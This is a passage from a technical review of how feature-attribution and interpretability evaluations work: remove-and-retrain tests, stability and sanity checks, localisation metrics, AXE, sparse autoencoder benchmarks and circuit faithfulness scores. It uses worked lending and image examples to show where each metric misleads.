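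This takes a lot of computation. The experiment required training 1,350 networks to cover 18 attribution methods, five levels of removal and three image collections, with five runs of each combination. Basic methods, including the slope of the output and integrated gradients, did no better than a random ranking. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy estimates, clearly did better.

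Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of ROAR: the retrained network isn't the one the attributions explain. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR is more informative about which features matter in the dataset than about a particular model. In the lender's records where income and pension always go together, a retrained model could use the pension in place of the missing income without losing accuracy. ROAR would then rate income as unimportant, although the original formula gives it 3 points and the pension none. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing several levels of removal, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last feature in a redundant group is removed.

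Their own demonstration on artificial data has this problem too. They generated 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label, and ranked them in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even though the first 12 features removed were supposedly useless. With retraining, it didn't fall until all 12 had been removed, which they count as a success for ROAR. However, their formula adds the same random noise to all 16 features, in different amounts. A linear model fitted to such data will generally give the 12 features some weight, because that cancels part of the noise in the other 4. The original model really did use them, so the test without retraining arguably gave an accurate measure of what the model relied on, while ROAR correctly measured which features carried information about the label.

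*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) raises another difficulty, which is that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. If a method removes exactly the outline of a bird, the hole is shaped like a bird, and accuracy may stay high because the method found the right pixels.

ROAR also seems to reward blurry heat maps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing the maps from one method raised its ROAR result to match the two leading methods, both of which produce smooth maps. For three other methods, the retrained model's accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

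Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, which they presented in a new version at a 2026 workshop, turned this suspicion into a systematic test. They started from a result in information theory. If A is a heat map, Z is the model and the method that produced it, and Ã is a version of the map altered without looking at the model or the image, then

$$I(Z;\tilde{A}\mid X) \le I(Z;A\mid X)$$

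where I(·;·|X) is the mutual information for a given image. In other words, blurring a map can't add information about the model. If blurring improves the ROAR score, the score must be rewarding something else.

ROAR can penalise a faithful explanation of a bad model. In a simple example, an image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the correct label is the colour of the first. If a model wrongly relies on the second pixel, a faithful attribution ranks that pixel higher. ROAR removes it, but the retrained model can still predict the label from the first pixel, so accuracy is perfect and the attribution gets the worst possible score. An attribution that always ranks the first pixel higher, whatever the model does, gets the best possible score because removing that pixel reduces accuracy to 50%.

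Song and colleagues compared ordinary heat maps with blurred copies on three image collections, using nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of the 81 comparisons, and another simple form of smoothing did so in 74, though some of the improvements were small. Song and colleagues also compared two ways of removing half of each bird photograph without using the model. A network retrained on photographs with scattered pixels removed reached 71% accuracy, but one retrained on photographs with a single rectangle removed reached only 28%. A method can therefore score well on ROAR by marking large connected areas, whether or not the model uses them.

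### Repairs that avoid full retraining

Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD in 2022. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removal harder to detect. The original network can then classify the image without retraining, so the test takes much less computation and uses the model being explained rather than a retrained one.

But ROAD, like ROAR, tends to give blurry maps better scores. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with ROAD, the two kinds of smoothing improved the score in 78 and 76 of 81 comparisons, slightly more often than with ROAR. They point out that ROAD still uses the heat map to choose which pixels to remove, so any smoothing happens before ROAD fills them in. The filling may even contribute to the problem, because neighbouring pixels can restore an isolated pixel almost exactly but not the middle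 of a large hole.

F-Fidelity, a more recent proposal, fine-tunes the original network, or trains it a little further, on inputs with randomly chosen parts masked. This gets the network used to gaps, and because the gaps are random, their positions reveal nothing about the label. The test then removes no more of the input than the fine-tuning did. F-Fidelity takes less computation than ROAR because one fine-tuned network can be used for every attribution method. However, fine-tuning changes the network, possibly including the features it relies on. Random gaps also don't look like the connected regions that many heat maps would remove, so the masked inputs may still be somewhat unfamiliar to the network. F-Fidelity also takes its masks from the heat map, so someone could smooth the map before this test too, although Song and colleagues tested only ROAR and ROAD.

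None of these repairs solves the problem completely. The original tests use the right model but unsuitable inputs, ROAR uses suitable inputs but a different model, and the other two have both problems to a lesser degree. Song and colleagues conclude that a better ROAR ranking alone isn't evidence that a heat map carries more information about the model. Readers should probably expect at least a comparison with random and blurred maps.

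### Predictions hidden in the choice of features

Some explanation methods train two networks together. A selector looks at the whole input and picks a few features, and a predictor has to give the right answer from those features alone. If the predictor succeeds, the features appear to be sufficient for the answer. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found that the selector can pass the answer to the predictor through its choice of features, whatever their values are.

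For the lender that approves only applicants with both income and savings, a selector could show the pension field for every approved applicant and the payment record for every rejected one. A predictor trained alongside it would soon learn that the pension field means "approved", and would be right every time from a single feature, even though neither field affects the lender's decision.

Jethani and colleagues trained a method called L2X to explain handwritten digits by selecting a single pixel, and its predictor identified 96.0% of the digits correctly. The pixel's position can encode the digit, since there are 784 positions and only ten digits, but its value alone can't contain that much information.

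Retraining doesn't help here, because a new network trained on the selected pixels, as in a version of ROAR that keeps features, would be able to learn the same code. Jethani and colleagues instead propose EVAL-X, which trains a separate predictor on images where each pixel has a 50% chance of being hidden. This predictor never sees the selector's choices during training, so it can't learn the code.

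| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X drops to roughly the level of guessing. Jethani and colleagues designed REAL-X to avoid this problem by training its predictor on random selections, the same way EVAL-X is trained, so its good score is partly a result of that shared design.

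The unfamiliar-input objection partly applies to EVAL-X too. Hiding each of 784 pixels with a coin flip almost always leaves between 350 and 430 visible, so the predictor's training included practically no images with only one visible pixel. It would probably do badly on such an image even if one pixel were enough. The conclusion about L2X still seems safe, because one pixel plainly isn't enough, but a moderate drop for a method that selects 20 or 30 pixels would be harder to interpret.

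Joint training can also lead the selector to omit a feature that matters. In one group of artificial datasets, the sign of an eleventh feature decided which of the other ten determined the label. The selector could omit the eleventh feature because its choice among the others already revealed the sign. L2X included it for only 24% to 62% of the records, depending on the dataset, and INVASE for 38% to 47%, although it was relevant to all of them. REAL-X always included it. In a medical example from Jethani and colleagues, a blood test for heart damage determines whether doctors should look at a heart scan or a chest X-ray. An explanation that listed only the scan would omit the reason for looking at it.

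They also asked two radiologists to rank the methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 out of 4, and L2X came last with 3.57. This agrees with EVAL-X, under which L2X's accuracy on the X-rays fell from 75% to 54%, which is close to chance because about half the images showed the condition. But the radiologists judged whether a doctor could use the regions, and a model could rely on something no doctor would look at.

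## Tests of stability, tests with scrambled models, and tests against a known answer

Stability tests also change the input, but only slightly, and they measure the change in the explanation rather than in the output. Other tests scramble the model or compare the explanation with a known answer.

### Stability under small changes

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that similar inputs should get similar explanations. Otherwise a user can't apply an explanation even to a nearly identical case. Their measure, the local Lipschitz estimate, is the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input:

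$$L(x) = \max_{\|y-x\|\le\epsilon} \frac{\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(y)\|}{\|x-y\|}$$

Here Φ(x) is the explanation for input x, y is any input within a small distance ε of x, and the double bars measure distance. Yeh and colleagues, who also devised infidelity, leave out the division and call the result max-sensitivity:

$$SENS_{MAX}(x) = \max_{\|y-x\|\le r} \|\Phi(y)-\Phi(x)\|$$

Lower scores are better on both measures. Nobody can try every nearby input, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use a program to search for the worst one, and Yeh and colleagues sample at random. Yes/no features can't change by a small amount, so for data with such features Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare each record only with similar records in the dataset.

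They tested seven attribution methods and found most of them unstable. When they added a little noise to a handwritten digit, the classifier's confidence barely changed, but the explanations varied, in some cases dramatically. They also altered a photograph of a dog in a way that a person wouldn't notice and that only changed the classifier's probability from 0.7308 to 0.7307. The heat maps for the two images, which showed the slope of the output with respect to each pixel, were very different.

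LIME and other methods that only query the model were less stable than methods that use its gradients. The search program had only 40 tries per input for LIME and SHAP and 200 for the others, so a more thorough search can't explain their worse scores. But LIME alters copies of the input at random, so some of the variation in its explanations might appear even if the input stayed the same.

A faithful explanation sometimes has to change abruptly between similar inputs. Suppose a lender gives 8 points for savings to applicants who earn under $30,000, and 8 points for a clean payment record to everyone else. Two applicants have both savings and a clean record, but one earns $29,990 and the other $30,010, so each scores 8. Removing one feature at a time correctly attributes the first applicant's 8 points to savings and the second's to the payment record.

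Max-sensitivity for either applicant is 11.3 if the radius reaches across the $30,000 line. With income in thousands of dollars, the applicants are 0.02 apart, so the Lipschitz estimate is at least 566. It grows without limit for applicants closer to the line. An explanation that credited savings for everyone would get a perfect 0 on both measures, but it would be wrong about the second applicant.

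Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explanation is the best possible one by their measure, max-sensitivity. Stassin and colleagues confirmed this by scoring fake explanations alongside real ones on photographs. A map that always highlighted the centre of the image came first on max-sensitivity. A filter that traces the edges in a photograph without using the model got one of the best scores on the Lipschitz estimate.

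Both measures also depend on scale. Recording income in dollars instead of thousands would cut the Lipschitz estimate in the lending example from 566 to 0.57. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal and use their estimate only to compare methods. Even in those comparisons, a method whose attributions were all ten times smaller would score ten times better.

Smoothing is an easy way to improve stability. SmoothGrad does this by averaging the model's slopes over many noisy copies of the input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad's Lipschitz constant is at most the model's steepest slope divided by twice the noise level. Doubling the noise therefore halves this limit, but also widens the region being averaged, which can hide a real change in the model's behaviour.

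Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing usually lowered both max-sensitivity and infidelity, so an explanation can become more stable without becoming less faithful. But a stability score is informative only alongside a measure of faithfulness.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves ask whether a stable explanation is appropriate for an unstable model. Their example is an image classifier that relies partly on background noise. They think someone debugging the classifier probably needs to see the noise in the explanation, whereas someone studying the subject of the photographs needs only the features that the classifier uses consistently. But a faithful explanation would include the noise, because the model used it.

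### Whether stability belongs to the model

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that nobody can call a model's explanations stable without naming the attribution method or checking several. They trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and compared each network's heat maps from before and after fine-tuning, using only the 2,430 images that all three classified correctly both times. The table shows the average overlap between the two maps, meaning the area both highlight divided by the area at least one highlights.

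| Network | LayerCAM heat maps | Grad-CAM++ heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks the most stable with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 does with Grad-CAM++. InceptionV3's score dropped most on COVID-19 images, from 0.720 with LayerCAM to 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 comes last with both methods, but the change in the top two places shows that a ranking from one method may not hold for another. Elangovan and Ting point out that a developer could report only the more flattering method.

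This differs from the stability that max-sensitivity measures, because here the image stayed the same and the network changed. A high overlap is not necessarily good, since fine-tuning may have led a network to rely on different parts of the X-ray, and a faithful heat map should then have changed too.

### Scrambling the model

An explanation should change when the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) test this by replacing a network's weights, which contain everything it has learned, with random numbers and comparing the new heat map with the original. They randomize all the layers at once, one layer at a time, or cumulatively from the output back. If the map hardly changes, it can't be describing what the network learned.

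For example, suppose scrambling turns the lending model, f = 3a + 2b + c + 2ab, into a + 3b + 2d. The Shapley attribution for an applicant with all four features changes from (4, 3, 1, 0) to (1, 3, 0, 2). The rank correlation between the two lists is 0, so the method passes. A faulty method that returned (0, 0, 0, 8) for every model would produce a correlation of 1 and fail.

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a second test, which compares heat maps from a network trained on the real labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not depend on the network's weights or its training data. Guided Backpropagation sends a signal back from the output to the pixels, discarding negative values on the way. It often produces a crisp,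 convincing outline of the object, but an edge filter can do the same without a network.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. The test compares one explanation with another, not with the model's behaviour, so it can't show whether the original map was right. Stassin and colleagues found that random maps did well, since a random map changes every time anyway. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) nevertheless takes low similarity after scrambling as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", though the result shows only that the regions depend on the weights. The same paper found higher similarity with ordinary correlation than with rank correlation, so the result also depends on the similarity measure.

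Even when a method fails, the cause may be the test images, since *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on them. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, any heat map may have little else to highlight. The paper instead used images that contained both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided Backpropagation and a plain map of the slopes both passed on these tasks, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

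Binder and colleagues raised two further objections in 2023. First, uninformative maps whose pixels vary independently of one another easily get high scores. Second, scrambling from the output backwards leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. Parts of the network that respond strongly to an image will probably still have a large effect on the output, even when the layers above them are random. A faithful explanation of the partly scrambled network should therefore resemble the explanation of the original network, and would score worse on the test as a result. They concluded that the test is unsuitable for ranking attribution methods.

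Hedström and colleagues proposed two revised tests in 2024. One averages the explanations over several noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The other scrambles the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes, so it needs no similarity measure.

The second revision assumes that a trained network should have simpler explanations than a scrambled one. That is plausible, but a faulty method could pass the test by giving all the credit to one feature that the trained network doesn't use and spreading credit evenly across features for the scrambled one. The revised tests are better at detecting explanations that ignore the model, but they can't show that an explanation is correct.

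### Agreement with marked regions

Localisation metrics compare a heat map with a region that a person has marked, such as a tumour on a scan. The pointing game gives 1 if the map's highest point is inside the region and 0 otherwise. Two other common measures are

$$IoU = \frac{|\tilde A \cap G|}{|\tilde A \cup G|}, \qquad EPG = \frac{\sum_{i\in G} A_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

where G is the marked region, A<sub>i</sub> is the weight the map gives to pixel i, and Ã is the part of the map that remains after applying a threshold. IoU, or intersection over union, measures overlap in the same way as Elangovan and Ting did. EPG, the energy-based pointing game, is the share of the map's weight that falls inside the region.

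Suppose a boat covers four patches of a photograph. Map 1 gives a weight of 6 to one boat patch and 4 to a patch of water. Map 2 gives 1.75 to each boat patch and 3 to a patch of water.

| Test | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, whole boat marked | 1 | 0 |
| EPG, whole boat marked | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| EPG, only Map 1's boat patch marked | 0.6 | 0.175 |
| IoU, whole boat marked, keep every highlighted patch | 0.2 | 0.8 |
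| IoU, whole boat marked, keep only the top patch | 0.25 | 0 |

Either map can win, depending on the metric, the marking and the threshold.

In *Unpacking the Evaluators*, Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) studied these choices on artificial 2D and 3D shapes, brain scans and chest scans. They derived four answers from each marked region: the region itself, its boundary, a box around it and a point inside it. They scored four heat-map methods against each answer, using a "soft" version of every metric, which uses the map's weights, and a "hard" version, which mostly relies on a threshold.

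The soft and hard versions ranked the answers fairly similarly for the flat shapes, with a rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation fell to 0.42 for the three-dimensional shapes and the brain scans, and to −0.17 for the chest scans. On the chest scans, switching between the versions changed which kind of answer best matched the heat maps for three of the four methods.

Karagoz and colleagues also varied the threshold, from keeping the top 1% of the map to keeping all of it. The Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two regions are at their worst-matched point, was the most sensitive to this change, and IoU and EPG were moderately sensitive. The pointing game was very stable, but this tells us little because its hard version uses only the highest point, which no threshold could affect.

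They recommend matching the metric to the kind of heat map, for example by using overlap for methods that highlight compact regions. This is reasonable for checking one method against medical annotations, but it would be a poor way to choose between methods, because each could be scored with the metric that suits it best.

The main problem with these tests is that the model may use evidence the annotator didn't mark, and no choice of metric or marking fixes this. If the boat classifier relies on water, an accurate heat map puts all its weight on the water and gets 0 on every test in the table, while a map that wrongly highlights the boat could get a perfect score. Karagoz and colleagues accept that a high score doesn't establish faithfulness, and note that methods that behave like edge detectors can score well even if they don't depend on the model's weights.

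### Models and data with a built-in answer

Researchers can avoid relying on annotators by building data in which only certain features predict the label. In the images with a digit and a shape, for example, the shape doesn't help a network trained to name the digit if the two are unrelated, so a good heat map should highlight the digit.

But the model might still use something its designers didn't intend, such as the 12 supposedly useless features in Hooker and colleagues' artificial data. A faithful explanation would then count as a mistake because it differs from the designers' answer.

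Building the model as well is safer. If the model is linear, researchers often use its coefficients as the correct explanation. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object that this gives every input the same answer. Suppose a model scores applicants as 3 × income + 2 × savings + payment record and ignores a fourth feature, so its coefficients are (3, 2, 1, 0). An applicant who has every feature except savings gets 3 points from income, none from savings and 1 from the payment record, so (3, 0, 1, 0) is a correct explanation of the score. Its top two features are income and the payment record, but the two largest coefficients belong to income and savings, so the explanation scores only 50% when the top two are compared.

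The coefficients correctly describe how much savings would add if the applicant had any. The known answer therefore has to match the question the explanation addresses.

Rawal and colleagues also complain that many of these comparisons use only the order or signs of the features. An explanation that ranks the first of two features higher gets the same score whether the model's weights are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98. This is a fair criticism of those formulas, but comparing magnitudes would solve the problem, so it isn't a reason to give up on tests against known answers.

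### AXE, a test without a known answer

Rawal and colleagues also reject tests that change the input. They object to the unrealistic inputs and to how much the choice of changes affects which method scores best. The tests have another problem when a model outputs only yes or no. Small changes to an applicant far from the cut-off don't affect the decision, so the features identified by right and wrong explanations all appear to have no effect. Changes large enough to reverse the decision are more likely to produce unrealistic applicants.

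An alternative, AXE, uses only real records and the model's outputs for them. For each record, it takes the n features that the explanation ranks highest and finds the k records most similar to it on those features alone. It then predicts the model's output for the original record from the model's outputs for those neighbours. The score is the share of these predictions that are correct. The premise is that the important features should be those that best predict the model's output.

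Consider the lender that approves only applicants with both income and savings. Suppose the four features are independent coin flips, there are plenty of records, and every applicant gets the same explanation. The expected scores are:

| Top two features in the explanation | AXE with n = 1 | AXE with n = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Income, savings | 75% | 100% |
| Pension, payment record | 75% | 75% |

AXE scores the correct explanation higher with n = 2, but with n = 1 it gives income and the unused pension the same score. The lender rejects 75% of applicants, so always predicting rejection is right 75% of the time, and knowing only the income doesn't improve on that. Rawal and colleagues also combine the scores for all values of n, which would separate the two explanations here.

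The main test by Rawal and colleagues uses models that base their decisions on race or gender but behave differently on the artificial records that LIME or SHAP generates. This makes LIME and SHAP attribute the decisions to a harmless feature, a trick known as fairwashing. Rawal and colleagues wrote explanations by hand that named either the protected feature or another one, and scored them for ten such models. They compared AXE with two measures, PGI and PGU, which record how much the output changes when the test alters the features ranked as important or unimportant.

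AXE gave the correct explanation the better score for all ten models, while PGI failed to do so for three and PGU for seven. This is good evidence that AXE resists this attack, which works by changing the model's behaviour on artificial inputs that AXE never uses. However, the test suits AXE, because each model's decisions on real records depend on a single feature. Explanations that named that feature scored between 0.955 and 1, but those that named features the models ignored still scored between 0.53 and 0.79. An AXE score of 0.75 therefore means little unless we also know the score from always guessing the more common output.

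A more serious problem is that a feature can predict the output without the model using it. If income and pension always occur together in the lender's records, an explanation that lists pension and savings scores 100% on AXE, just like one that lists income and savings. A developer could exploit this to hide a model's use of race by naming a harmless feature that closely tracks it. The features that hid the discrimination in Rawal and colleagues' test scored at most 0.765, so they can't have been close substitutes for the protected feature.

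AXE also ignores the size of the attributions, as do the comparisons with coefficients that Rawal and colleagues criticise.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, repeat the fairwashing results and apply AXE to groups of models that make similar predictions. They say explanations should reveal when such models work differently, and that AXE supports this. But suppose one lender uses income, another uses the pension, and the two always occur together. Both lenders then make the same decision on every record, so AXE gives any explanation the same score for both, although the explanation can be faithful to only one.

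## Measures for explanations of a network's internals

The tests described so far compare an explanation with a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers who explain how a language model works inside can also change its internal signals and observe the effect. This gives them more to measure, but they still have no known correct explanation to compare theirs with.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Each layer represents each token as an activation vector, a long list of numbers.

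### Sparse autoencoders

One number in an activation vector often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that translates the vector into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from the few that are active. Researchers hope each feature will stand for one recognisable concept, such as words expressing kindness.

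The simplest score is L0, the average number of active features per token. It ignores how strongly each feature is active, just as a count of the non-zero entries in an attribution ignores their size. Reconstruction error is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. Researchers often convert it into explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy no better than the average vector.

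A close copy can still lose something the model needs. Researchers therefore put the rebuilt vector back into the model and measure the loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define the share of loss recovered as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where H<sub>orig</sub> is the loss of the untouched model, H* is the loss with the rebuilt vector, and H<sub>0</sub> is the loss with the vector set to zero.

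In an invented example, the untouched model has a loss of 3.0, the reconstruction gives 3.2, and zeroing the layer gives 12.0. The share recovered is 8.8/9, or 97.8%. If the comparison were a milder replacement with a loss of 7.0, the same reconstruction would score 3.8/4, or 95%. A much worse reconstruction, with a loss of 4.0, would still score 89% against the zeroed layer.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) objected to zeroing because it does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Measured against zeroing, its SAE with 16 million features recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss. Yet with the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The paper proposed reporting the compute percentage instead, but the comparison with zeroing is still used, for example in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

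Researchers usually plot loss recovered against L0 and prefer the SAE with the better trade-off. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features could use a separate feature for every possible vector, which would give it an L0 of 1 and perfect reconstruction without explaining anything.

Feature absorption is a more realistic problem. Suppose one SAE has the features "mammal" and "pig", so the word "pig" activates both, and another has "pig" and "mammal except pig", so the word activates only one. The second SAE has a lower L0 and can rebuild the vector just as well, but anyone who uses its mammal feature to find mammals will miss pigs.

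### Whether these scores predict anything useful

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics. Two of these were loss recovered and a score for written labels, described below. The others were:

| Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features can identify a concept such as sentiment |
| Absorption | How often a feature misses cases that another feature has taken over |
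| RAVEL | Whether an edit can move Paris to Japan while the model still says Parisians speak French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of one subject but not of others |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the features for one class harms only the classifier for that class |

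A better trade-off between L0 and loss recovered didn't reliably lead to better scores on other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features at the same time, were slightly worse than the leading designs on that trade-off but did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual values of L0. Increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved loss recovered and the label scores. It also worsened absorption for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs.

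This is evidence that the traditional scores fail to predict the other scores. It is weaker evidence that they fail to predict practical value, because Karvonen and colleagues describe sparse probing and absorption as diagnostic, and simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks.

Some newer metrics also have problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the SAEBench evaluations, which he had helped to build. When the tests removed 500 features, both SCR and TPP scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse. He also built artificial activations from 16,384 known features so he could check each SAE against them. At its standard setting, SCR ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP scores barely correlated (−0.03) with how closely an SAE's features matched the true ones.

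Chanin recommends dropping both SCR and TPP. That weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, which came first on five metrics, including these two.

The most reliable metric in the audit was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. When Chanin rescored the same SAE with different random seeds, the results typically varied by only about 0.2%. But even this version did not reliably distinguish similar SAEs. When four variants of the Matryoshka design were each trained from three random seeds, a different variant scored best for each seed on several other metrics, so a researcher who trained each variant once could easily mistake luck for an improvement.

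### Comparisons with random and simple alternatives

An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction for rebuilding the vector. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with versions with random parts. One kept its random decoder directions fixed throughout training, and another kept its random encoder fixed. A third let the decoder directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

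The third version came close to the ordinary, fully trained SAEs. Its explained variance was 0.79 against their 0.85, its labels scored 0.88 against 0.90, and it matched or beat them on RAVEL. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these metrics aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

That conclusion is most convincing for sparse probing, where permanently random directions scored 0.70, the same as fully trained ones. The random directions did much worse on explained variance (0.58) and on RAVEL (0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74).

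The third version was also less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so each could turn by up to 37 degrees. The vectors have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Turning 37 degrees towards a meaningful direction therefore raises the similarity to it from about 0 to 0.6, so training could still bring the directions much closer to meaningful ones.

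Korznikov and colleagues have stronger evidence against reconstruction as a measure. They trained SAEs of four designs on artificial vectors made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth 43%. The features they recovered were almost all common.

Comparisons with random baselines have exposed weak metrics for image models too. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) scored trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. A measure of whether each feature responds to a single concept gave them all similar scores, and another measure gave the untrained SAE the highest score. The paper's own measures, which match features to concepts people had marked in the images, did distinguish them.

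Researchers still dispute whether SAEs beat simpler tools. Chanin cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which prompting a model changed its behaviour more effectively than steering it (amplifying a feature while the model writes). *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports better results from steering than Wu and colleagues did and argues that SAEs can outperform simple methods. It concedes that prompting is likely to be hard to match, because the model was trained to respond to prompts.

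### Circuits

The best-known example of a circuit, a group of connected parts that does one job, comes from Wang and colleagues. In 2022, they studied how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is "Mary".

Wang and colleagues asked for three things. A faithful circuit behaves like the whole model when everything outside it is switched off. A complete circuit leaves out nothing that the model uses for the task, and a minimal one contains nothing unnecessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores the first two with the formulas

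$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where m is average performance on the task, M is the whole model, C is the circuit alone, C̄ is everything except the circuit, and ∅ is the model with everything switched off. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model should be unable to do the task without it. Performance is often the logit difference, which is how much more strongly the model favours the right answer than the wrong one.

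Minimality has no single formula. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) simply reports the share of the model's connections that the circuit uses.

Backup parts make the three requirements hard to satisfy together. Suppose two parts, A and B, can each do a task alone, so that the logit difference is 4 if either is on and 0 if both are off. A circuit containing only A has a perfect faithfulness score of 1, but its completeness score is also 1, the worst possible, because B can still do the task without A. A circuit containing both parts scores perfectly on both formulas, but a minimality test that removes one part at a time would mark each as unnecessary.

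Suppose one circuit contains only component A, another contains only component B, and both are equally faithful. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this circuit non-uniqueness and measures it by the overlap between the circuits. A high faithfulness score therefore shows that a circuit can do the task, but not that it is the only explanation.

*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) addresses the same problem with a score called "kill" for the effect of disabling the circuit in the otherwise intact model. The score is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the effect is as large as that of disabling every part under study. In the example, the circuit with only A scores 0, and the circuit with both parts scores 1.

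Real circuits can be large. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. A set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin in favour of the right answer. A set of 189 heads did better than the intact model, while random sets did worse. But the paper says its account isn't minimal, and it is unclear whether a circuit that outperforms the model should count as more faithful or less.

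### How the method of removal changes the score

Switching off, or ablating, part of a network means replacing its signal with something else, and the choice of replacement matters as much here as the choice of baseline does for attributions. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, 2024) compared seven earlier studies of language models and found that no two used the same method. They then retested the circuit from Wang and colleagues, who had replaced the signals of parts outside it with averages and reported that the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

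Replacing the signals on individual connections instead of whole parts gave a median score well over 100%. Using signals from other prompts instead of averages lowered the scores, and so did replacing signals at every token. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

The score even depended on whether averaging came before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 and 1. Averaging first gives 1.5/2.05, or 73%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 1,000%, which average 525%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit, and some individual prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore have a good average score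 but match the model on few individual prompts.

Some of these methods measure different things, so their results can differ without either being wrong. Setting a signal to zero removes everything in it, including information that is the same for every prompt, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. Replacing the signal with an average keeps that shared information and removes only what varies between prompts. Miller and colleagues suggest using zeros to study how the model decides to produce a name, and averages to study how it chooses between the names.

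They demonstrated the difference on a tiny model whose exact workings they knew. One connection carried only the position of each character. Zeroing it broke the model, but replacing it with the signal from another input changed nothing, since the positions were the same. The connection therefore belongs to the correct circuit when signals are zeroed but not when they are replaced. An earlier study had tested three circuit-finding algorithms that used replacement signals, but had compared their results with the correct circuit for zeroing, so all three seemed to fail. Compared with the correct circuit for replacement, all three were perfect.

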